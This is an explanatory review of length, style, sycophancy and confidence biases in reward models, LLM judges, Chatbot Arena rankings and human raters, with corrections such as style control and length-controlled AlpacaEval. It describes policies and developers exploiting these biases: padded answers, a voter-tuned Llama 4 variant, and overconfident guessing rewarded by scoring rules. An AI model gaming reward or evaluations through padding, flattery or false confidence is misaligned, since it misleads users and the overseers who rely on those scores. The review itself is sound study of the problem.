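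The newer models don't penalise length everywhere. When Fein and colleagues had them score 64 answers to each of several hundred general requests, the correlation between length and reward for the same request ranged from −0.06 to +0.13. Across all the answers in RewardBench2, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. The RewardBench2 correlations are hard to interpret because they pool answers to different questions. A reward model can score every answer to one question higher than every answer to another without changing how it ranks the answers to either question.

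The correction works inside the reward model. Before giving a score, the model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, *h*, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Fein and colleagues averaged these points for the padded solutions and for the short ones. The line from one average to the other gives a direction, *p*, that stands for length. For any new answer, they measured how far it lies along that direction and subtracted that part:

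$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Setting α to 1 removes the whole component along *p*, and the model computes the score from what is left. The final step in most reward models is a weighted sum, *w* · *h*, so the correction changes the score by −(*p* · *h*)(*w* · *p*). The factor *w* · *p* is positive if the model rewards length and negative if it penalises length. The same procedure therefore lowers the scores of long answers in DeBERTa and raises them in the newer models, without anyone having to specify which bias each model has.

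Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. But *UNMASK* (2026), which searches datasets for shortcuts, found that length, markdown headings and apologetic refusals partly predict which answers RewardBench2 counts as correct. A reward model could therefore lose points on it because it stopped relying on length.

Fein and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems. The correction brought the link between length and reward close to zero, and average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The four newer models picked correct solutions about as often as before. They did give padded solutions lower rewards, but this seems to have had little effect on their accuracy when the candidates were ordinary solutions that nobody had padded on purpose.

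Two other biases persisted. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" made the reward models 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to score it above a wrong one. The same kind of correction reduced this penalty to less than 4 points in every model. Sycophancy was harder to remove. On questions they could otherwise answer, the reward models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement often removed useful agreement. With AllenAI-Llama-8B on mathematics questions, agreement with correct suggestions fell from 96% to 28%, while agreement with wrong ones rose from 76% to 89%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that even a correction that works may push the policy towards another surface feature.

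### Memorising who wrote and who judged

Fein and colleagues also found that all five reward models gave somewhat higher scores to text resembling the output of one model, Qwen2.5-7B. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for the source of such biases in two preference datasets. In PRISM, 1,396 people rated answers from 21 language models, while all the answers in Community Alignment came from a single model.

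Researchers trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of the data, so that each comparison was included in 20 runs and left out of 5. For each comparison, they averaged the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice in each group of runs, then subtracted the average for the runs without the comparison from the average for the runs with it. If the model gives the choice an average probability of 90% after training on it and 55% otherwise, the difference is 0.35. A large difference means that the model has memorised the choice and could not have predicted it from the other comparisons.

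In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors of memorisation was which language model had written the answers. The reward models learned to favour the style of certain language models, and did badly on new comparisons in which a rater had preferred an answer from a less favoured one. They had to memorise such comparisons to fit them in training. This preference has some basis, because people generally liked the favoured models better. But a policy could earn the same bonus by imitating a favoured model's style without matching its quality.

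In Community Alignment, the reward models did badly on new comparisons from users with no more than secondary education. These users didn't differ from the rest in their command of English or in the topics they discussed. Almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less schooling. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models were memorising something about how the dataset's makers had recruited raters.

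Length followed a similar pattern. The reward models correctly predicted new comparisons in which the longer or more complex answer had won, but had to memorise comparisons in which it had lost. Because it has memorised these exceptions, a reward model checked on its own training data looks less reliant on length than it will be on new answers, including those that a policy writes during RLHF.

The reward models in this study had only 1 billion parameters, although a less thorough repeat with 3 billion gave similar results. The findings also show only associations, because the researchers didn't change an answer's authorship or length to see whether the reward changed.

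### When the right length depends on the question

Some questions need long answers, though all of these studies treat a preference for length as suspect. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes its own correction, acknowledges that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and that users sometimes ask for detail. If so, a reward model that ignores length will misjudge what some users want.

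Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built a reward model that takes the question into account. It computes one score for quality and another for length, and a third component reads the question and decides how much the length score should count:

$$\text{reward} = \text{quality} + \text{weight(question)} \times \text{length score}$$

They compared it on WebGPT with an ordinary reward model and two that suppress length for every question.

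| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when the longer answer won | Errors when the shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced training data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Separate length score, discarded | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Weight depends on the question | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by whether the rater had chosen the longer answer. They call the pairs in the third column "length-sensitive" and those in the fourth "length-neutral", as if they were two kinds of question. But a rater may choose the longer answer because the question called for detail, because that answer happened to be correct, or because it looked impressive. The table shows that suppressing length everywhere replaces one kind of error with another and loses some accuracy, but it can't show that the questions themselves call for different lengths.

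Better evidence comes from posts on four advice forums, covering academia, cooking, baking and law, where the link between length and human ratings varied in strength. To test how much each reward model relied on length, Bu and colleagues lengthened one answer in a pair, shortened the other, and measured how much the model's accuracy changed. Their own model's reliance on length matched the differences between forums more closely than the other models' did. Policies trained on it wrote shorter answers than those trained on the ordinary reward model (228 tokens against 261). GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the answers from policies trained on Bu and colleagues' model in 37% of comparisons and those from the ordinary policies in 28%.

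The objection that no single weight for length suits every question is probably right, although adjusting the weight raised accuracy by only one percentage point. The adjustment also depends on the raters' judgement. If long legal answers easily impress them, the component that sets the weight will learn to reward length in legal answers.

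## Public votes on chatbot answers

Paid raters are expensive, but many people will compare chatbots for free. In 2023, LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena, a website that has collected votes from the public ever since. It later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. Its ranking matters commercially. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

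### From votes to a ranking

On Arena, a visitor types a question, two randomly chosen models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* explains that votes cast after that don't count towards the ranking. Hiding the names stops visitors from voting for a brand, but they can still choose an answer for its style. Because visitors bring their own questions, Arena has no answer key, and someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer may be unable to tell which reply is right.

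Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, giving one score to each model instead of one to each answer. Its current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require at least 1,000 votes for a model before it appears in the ranking. Scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

If a model habitually writes long answers and voters like them, the formula counts this as strength. In 2024 LMSYS tried to separate the two. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes "style control", which adds four features of the answers to the formula: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. (Chatbots produce the last three with Markdown, a simple system of formatting marks.)

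$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Here *r* is a model's score, as before. Each *z* measures how much more of a feature A's answer has than B's, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. The fitting procedure chooses all the scores and weights together. To calculate *z* for length, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' token counts, *t*, by their sum:

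$$z = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{t_A - t_B}{t_A + t_B}\right)$$

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a ratio of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The normalising step puts the four features on a common scale, on which one unit is probably one standard deviation. LMSYS fitted the formula with different sets of features and found these weights:

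| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest weight. Lists seem to matter much more when length is left out, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

If models A and B have equal scores and formatting but A's answer is one unit longer, A leads by 0.249 and should win 56% of the votes. If B is the better model, with a score 0.2 higher, it would win 55% of the votes at equal length. But if A's answers are always one unit longer, B's lead becomes 0.2 − 0.249 = −0.049, and B wins only 49%. The ordinary ranking would then put A first, while the style-controlled ranking would put B first.

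### Small effects on votes, large effects on ranks

Length predicts individual votes poorly. If one unit is a standard deviation and length differences follow a bell curve, guessing that the longer answer wins would correctly predict only about 55% of votes between equally strong models with similar formatting. That is close to the 56% in the WebGPT data.

A ranking averages over many votes, though, which removes random noise but not a consistent advantage. After 1,000 votes, chance typically moves a win rate by about 1.6 percentage points, while a model that is always one unit longer keeps its full 6-point advantage, worth about 43 points on the Elo scale. For comparison, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the company's open-source ranking code, fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking to votes released in July 2025, and only 57 points separate first place from ninth.

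It isn't surprising, then, that style control changed some ranks a lot. These are overall ranks from the 2024 analysis, in which models that the votes could not clearly separate shared a rank:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
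| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini were small, cheap models, and many users had wondered why they ranked so high. Claude 3 Opus, an older and larger model, moved up when the ranking controlled for style. It ranked eighth with control for Markdown alone and tenth with control for length as well. The leading model stayed first in every version, so style can't explain the whole ranking.

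### Emojis, cheerfulness and Llama 4 Maverick

By 2025 many new models on the site sounded more excited than their predecessors. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to emoji count and tone. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, with 54% of the votes. Arena attributes this to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. These raw win rates may partly reflect that newer and better models happened to be more cheerful. The regression is better evidence because it gives each model its own score. A positive tone still helped in that analysis. With tone, emojis and formatting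 controlled, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, which put the model second. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. The version that people could download was a different one. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, changed its rules and added the downloadable version, which first ranked 32nd.

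The gap between second and 32nd place shows how much a company could gain by entering a version made for the voters. It doesn't measure how much the emojis helped, because Meta may have changed more than style. The experimental version also kept much of its appeal and was ninth in the July 2025 ranking, which had no style control.

Under the current rules, a developer who wants an early ranking must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Developers may still test several unreleased versions anonymously and see the results privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical paper from April 2025 that Willison discusses, counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Testing 27 versions and releasing the one voters like best is a form of best-of-*n* selection, applied to whole models instead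 of answers. This selection can favour a surface feature even if the developer never trains on a vote.

### How Arena uses style control now

Arena has since made style control part of its ordinary ranking. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 Arena returned its ranking of models that search the web to the plain Bradley-Terry formula by default, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. This exception implies that style control was the default for ordinary chat. Arena publishes the text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

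The same technique now corrects other biases. Since March 2026, the site has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models partway through. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models made by the same company as the model they had been talking to. In May 2026, Arena added a term for each bias. The correction for position is easier to defend than the one for length, because an answer's position can't make it better.

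### The same idea applied to an LLM judge

Before LMSYS introduced style control, researchers at Stanford had used a similar regression on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model rates the answers. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 requests. For each pair of answers, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

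The win rate was easy to manipulate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the models to be as concise or as detailed as possible, and recorded their win rates against the baseline's standard answers.

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
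| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Original | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Corrected | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | Original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Original | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Corrected | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |

One sentence in the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself from 50% to 64%. Some of the drop from the instruction to be concise could be justified, because a short answer may leave out something useful, but the corrected figures vary much less.

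The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote equally long answers. Dubois and colleagues first fitted a formula with three parts to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\text{model} + \varphi \cdot \tanh\left(\frac{\text{difference in length}}{\text{its standard deviation}}\right) + \text{request}\right)$$

The first part is the model's overall strength, and the last accounts for some requests being harder for it than others. The middle part uses the function tanh, which flattens as the difference grows. It is 0.76 for a difference of one standard deviation and 0.96 for two, so doubling an already large difference adds little. The researchers then set the middle part to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over the 805 requests. Unlike LMSYS, they gave each model its own weight φ for length.

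Dubois and colleagues also had to close a loophole in the length correction. A developer could cut short a model's answers to questions it handles badly. The answers would lose, but the regression would attribute this to their length, and the correction would discount those losses. The researchers therefore added a small penalty on large length weights, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's ability where possible.

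After the correction, the ranking correlated 0.98 with that of Chatbot Arena, up from 0.94, across 38 models. With so few models, the improvement falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. The largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF, and the researchers suspect that their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

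The higher correlation doesn't show that human voters ignored length. The Arena ranking used for the comparison predates style control, so it included any credit voters gave to long answers. More likely, the judge overvalued length more than the voters did, and removing that preference brought the two rankings closer together.

### What the adjustment can take away

Both corrections rest on observational data, because nobody ran an experiment that gave voters the same answer at two lengths. The regression estimates the weight of length from the difference in success that remains between votes with a large gap in length and votes with a small one. But as LMSYS points out, step-by-step reasoning can make an answer longer and more likely to be correct, in which case the weight for length includes some of the value of the reasoning.

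Suppose that two models are identical except that model A shows its working and model B doesn't. The working makes A's answers one unit longer and wins A 56% of the votes, entirely because it helps readers catch mistakes. Style control would subtract 0.249 from A's lead, which would leave the two models rated equal. A model that padded its answers by the same amount and won the same share of votes would receive the same correction.

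Style control can also remove too little of the effect of style. Any feature that isn't in the formula still affects a model's score, so before 2025 a cheerful tone counted as strength even in the style-controlled ranking, and confident wording may still count. The formula also uses one weight for length on every kind of question, although Arena's experience with search shows that the effect of length varies. The score that remains after style control is the part of a model's popularity that the chosen features don't explain, so "substance" is too strong a name for it.

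Whether to use the adjustment depends partly on the purpose of the ranking. The uncorrected ranking may be the better guide for choosing a chatbot that people will enjoy using, because a clear layout is an advantage there. If the model will answer questions that its users can't check, the corrected ranking is probably safer, though it doesn't replace a test with an answer key.

### What people say they want and what they reward

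Researchers can at least ask people whether they value the features they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM, one of the datasets in which reward models had memorised raters' choices. Before chatting, participants rated how important it was to them that an AI model be factual, helpful, safe and so on. Each then held about six conversations. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening question, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

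Length had the strongest link with the ratings of any feature the researchers measured, although they had not asked about it in the survey. Among answers to the same question, an answer one standard deviation longer got 5.6 more points, after adjustment for model, screen position and the answer's other features. Similarity to the question was associated with 3.7 more points, and lists and headings with 1.9 more. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with 2.1 fewer points, and words of caution made no difference.

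Even so, these features explained little of the variance in ratings within a conversation. Which model wrote an answer and where it appeared on the screen accounted for 19.5%, and adding all twelve text features raised this to 25.6%. Adding only the five features that the survey had not covered, including length and formatting, raised it from 19.5% to 23.1%. These increases somewhat understate the total effect of style, because the effect of a model's usual length is already counted under which model wrote the answer.

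Later in each conversation, participants chose between two answers from the same model, so differences between models could not affect the choice. The weights learned from the opening answers predicted the preferred answer in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Length still helped by 1.8 points. An answer's length, layout and other measurable features therefore predict an individual choice only slightly better than chance, though a consistent difference in length could still affect a ranking.

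Participants who said they cared more than others about an attribute, such as creativity, gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong in it. But participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, and answers with lists as more helpful. A person who sincerely rewards what seems informative can therefore also be rewarding length. Nobody checked the answers' accuracy, so these perceptions may often have been right.

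Many participants also seem to have wanted longer answers. In their written comments, 24% asked at least once for more length or detail, and 7% asked for less. These figures miss many indirect requests, but the requests did match behaviour, since people who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. The data come from late 2023, when the models in the study worked under a length limit, and the median answer had only 57 words. Wanting a longer answer than that is hardly a bias, and Chen and colleagues' results are less informative about the much longer answers that chatbots write today.

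### Clinicians' choices and their own safety ratings

Experts can judge medical answers better than the public can, but they may also favour polished ones. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 choices by more than 700 clinicians between anonymous answers to medical questions. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 for harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities. The answers they preferred tended to be longer.

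The most popular model, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings. The second most popular, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2%. The researchers conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety and report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures. However, the figures they list for twelve models give a correlation of about −0.06, so popularity and safety seem unrelated rather than opposed. This comparison is also weak, because the models did not all answer the same questions, and some had to interpret heart traces and other images, where failures were common.

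Comparing each clinician's choice with the same clinician's scores avoids that problem. In 5,168 such comparisons, clinicians chose the answer they had rated less harmless only 4.0% of the time, and the one they had rated less accurate 2.1% of the time. The researchers emphasise that the chosen answer was no better on harmlessness in 46% of cases and no better on accuracy in 39%, but nearly all of these were ties. If two answers are equally safe, choosing the clearer or more complete one is reasonable.

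Elhassan and colleagues also found that "surface" features predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of how well a model fits choices) of 0.59 against 0.55. The surface features were length and the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness. Judging completeness requires knowing what a good answer should contain, and in medicine an answer that omits a warning sign can be dangerous. The result therefore doesn't distinguish a preference for length from a preference for completeness.

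## Confident and hedged answers to factual questions

Confidence is easier to separate from an answer's content than length is. "It's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott" both correctly name the capital of Mauritania, but the second includes a hedge, a phrase that expresses doubt. A hedge can be a sign that an answer is wrong, so a rater who marks down a hedged answer may be making a mistake or using good evidence, depending on what the rater knows and what the verdict is for.

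### Fewer reported errors in assertive answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides factual errors. Five language models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority, as if they knew it very well, while a baseline version had no such instruction. Crowdworkers, whose guidelines asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate.

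| Instruction to the model | Error rate, crowdworkers | Error rate, researchers | First rate as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowdworkers found errors in assertive answers about a third as often as in cautious ones, while the researchers found errors in assertive answers twice as often as in cautious ones.

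The direction of this distortion is more certain than its size. The researchers' percentages match 6 errors in 48 answers, 12 in 59 and 14 in 57, so the rise in true errors could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. The crowdworkers' figures come from a few hundred answers per version, so the fall from 7.1% to 2.2% is probably real.

The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone, so the answers weren't counterfactual pairs. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model with the cautious instruction explained how to make ordinary gin. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, which may be why the researchers found fewer errors in them. Crowdworkers nevertheless reported more errors in the cautious answers than in the baseline ones, which makes their verdicts harder to defend.

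People's general impression of an answer may affect whether they see errors in it. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers next to the wrong question. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in these answers, although a mismatched question doesn't make a fact false. Overall quality ratings from a separate group had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. Good answers may just sound more assertive, but a model trained on these ratings could also score higher by sounding sure.

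### Certainty phrases in preference data

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, compared with 0.82 for replies containing "strengtheners" such as "I'm certain" and −1.86 for those containing "weakeners" such as "I'm not sure". At these average scores, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a plain statement a 99.7% chance of beating a weakened one.

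That gap is weak evidence about correct answers that contain a hedge. Zhou and colleagues describe a test in which the reply was only an opening phrase such as "I think it's", with no city after it. A low score is reasonable for an unfinished sentence.

In the four preference datasets behind the reward model, weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so raters chose about 47% of the texts with a weakener, compared with 50% of texts in general. Strengtheners were slightly rarer in chosen texts (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%), so the raters weren't rewarding emphatic certainty. In direct comparisons, raters chose weakened texts 8% less often than strengthened ones and 9% less often than plain ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones.

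Zhou and colleagues conclude that human raters are biased against uncertainty, but they didn't check which texts were correct. When they tested nine language models on multiple-choice questions, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%. If hedged texts in the preference data are also wrong more often, a rater who judged only by correctness would reject them more often too. One of the four datasets is synthetic, judging by its name, so some of the choices may not have been made by people. There is better evidence that reward models give hedged answers lower scores, since Fein and colleagues found this in 2026 using correct answers.

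### LLM judges with an answer key

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test built from 2,000 answers to factual questions, each already known to be correct or incorrect. GPT-4o added a phrase expressing certainty (a strengthener) to one copy of each answer and a phrase expressing uncertainty (a weakener) to another, drawing on the phrases that Zhou and colleagues had found most often. People checked the results. An LLM judge sees the question, a reference answer and one version, and decides whether that version is correct. The table shows how often five judges accepted correct answers that GPT-4 had written.

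| Judge | Plain | With strengthener | With weakener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

The judges also rejected more of the wrong answers when they were hedged. Llama-3-8B rejected 47% of GPT-4's wrong answers in the plain version and 87% in the hedged one. But it also rejected half of the correct answers in the hedged version, so it hadn't become better at spotting errors.

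Some of these rejections may be fair. About 10% of the weakeners were "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and 4% were "I don't know". A reply that opens with either phrase and then names the right person is partly a refusal. "Seems unlikely", at 7%, could reverse the meaning of an answer. So the penalty for a mild "I think" might be smaller than the average penalty.

A second part of EMBER contains 823 pairs of replies to an instruction, one correct and one incorrect, with no reference answers. GPT-4o picked the correct reply 93.3% of the time when both were plain, and 88.3% of the time when only the correct one was hedged. Llama-3-8B fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

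A small penalty can matter more when neither answer is clearly wrong. A Llama-3-70B judge preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. In many of these pairs both answers were probably acceptable, so a judge could reasonably prefer the one without needless doubt. Still, this judge would be a problem for a developer who wants a model to admit uncertainty, because it would rank that model below a weaker one.

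The researchers tried warning the Llama-3-70B judge that certainty phrases might be deceptive, and asking it to reason step by step. Both reduced the penalty in the paired test. But when the judge graded single answers with a reference, step-by-step reasoning increased the penalty. Hedging lowered the acceptance of GPT-4's correct answers by 13.6 points with the reasoning and 3.0 points without it. Some newer grading prompts are more explicit, such as the one in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), which tells judges not to penalise a correct answer for being cautious, brief or hedged. EMBER's five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with current ones.

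### Why people penalised hedges in one study and not the other

Nine people also judged 100 of the EMBER answers, three for each version. They were right 87.3% of the time on both plain answers and answers with strengtheners, and 87.0% of the time on answers with weakeners. The researchers conclude that people don't share the judges' bias, which seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues.

The reference answer probably explains most of the difference. Someone who can see that the correct answer is "Neil Young" learns nothing from a hedge in front of "Neil Young". The raters behind ordinary preference data usually have no reference answer, so they may treat doubt as a sign of error. The tasks also differ, because EMBER measured judgments of whether an answer was correct, while preference data record which answer someone liked better. A person can prefer the answer without a hedge even when both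 are correct.

In EMBER, the researchers added hedges to both right and wrong answers, so the hedges carried no information about correctness. But the hedges in Zhou and colleagues' datasets were already in the original texts and may well have marked the weaker texts.

The human test was also small, with 300 verdicts per version. In EMBER's published figures, hedging lowered GPT-4o's accuracy over all 2,000 answers by about 10 points, Llama-3-8B's by about 26, and Llama-3-70B's by only about 1. People do seem to be less biased than GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, but so few verdicts can't rule out a human bias as small as Llama-3-70B's, or one as slight as the preference for unhedged texts in Zhou and colleagues' data.

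In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers looked for factual errors, much as EMBER's participants did, but unlike them had no answer key. Tone influenced the crowdworkers strongly, which suggests that the key matters more than the wording of the task. A proper test would show the same hedged and plain answers to four groups, two with a key and two without. In each pair, one group would be asked which answer is correct and the other which is better.

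### How hedges and explanations affect users

Chatbot users are usually like raters without an answer key. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. Most participants lacked the expertise to judge the answers themselves, so they had to rely on the model's explanation.

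The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a person gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With ordinary explanations, people scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

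In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the expressed confidence and the length of the explanations separately. An explanation might begin "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the certainty phrase. More confident wording and longer explanations both raised people's confidence, but the longer explanations did not make people better at recognising correct answers. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that the researchers attributed to chance based on their statistical analysis.

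*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in a different task. When 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

People's sensitivity to hedges can also help them. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the judgements in which the two agreed. In those judgements, people's estimates were more accurate, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because a hedge can make someone doubt an answer without supplying a better one. A hedge is more useful to someone who can look the answer up.

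In Zhou and colleagues' user study, people could rely on the AI's answer or look it up themselves. They relied on the AI about 90% of the time when it expressed certainty and about as often when it stated the answer plainly, so they treated a plain statement like a claim of certainty. When the AI expressed doubt, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time. In a longer game with feedback, one group saw five confident wrong answers early on. In later rounds, when the wording was reliable again, this group made the right decision 86% of the time. A group that had instead seen five needlessly hedged correct answers recovered to 98%. These studies used English speakers in the United States, but *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports overreliance in other languages too.

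### Two causes of overconfident models

Raters who dislike hedges may make models overconfident, and so may the tests used to evaluate them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses when it is unsure will therefore score higher than one that admits it is unsure.

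*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that answer from a collection of documents, uses a scoring rule that subtracts *k* points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - k(1 - p)$$

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and "I don't know" scores 0. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if its probability of being correct, *p*, is at least *k*/(*k* + 1). Without a penalty (*k* = 0), guessing never lowers the expected score. With *k* = 4, the model should answer only if it is at least 80% sure. A model that is 30% sure can expect 0.3 points from a guess when *k* = 0 and −2.5 when *k* = 4.

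Even an unbiased grader with a perfect answer key would reward guessing if the rule gives no points for "I don't know". But the rule doesn't explain why guesses sound confident. A grader who looks only at the city gives "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott" the same point as "It's Nouakchott". A rater who dislikes hedges, however, would reward the model for leaving out "I'm not sure, but I think".

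Zhou and colleagues' comparison of models before and after RLHF fits this second explanation. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the earlier versions used more weakeners than strengtheners, and the RLHF versions did the opposite. But other aspects of the training may also have differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the raters' effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that a length penalty might also remove hedges.

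The two causes need different fixes. Penalising wrong answers in tests won't correct a reward model that gives hedged answers lower scores, and correcting the reward model won't help if developers still choose between models using tests that reward guessing.

### When a hedge should affect the verdict

Hedges should make no difference to a rater who has a reliable answer key and is judging only correctness. Without a key, a hedge can be evidence of whether the answer is correct, and its value depends on how the model uses hedges. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a rater with no other information would be right to trust the unhedged answers more. But 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, and the degree of expressed certainty separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.56.

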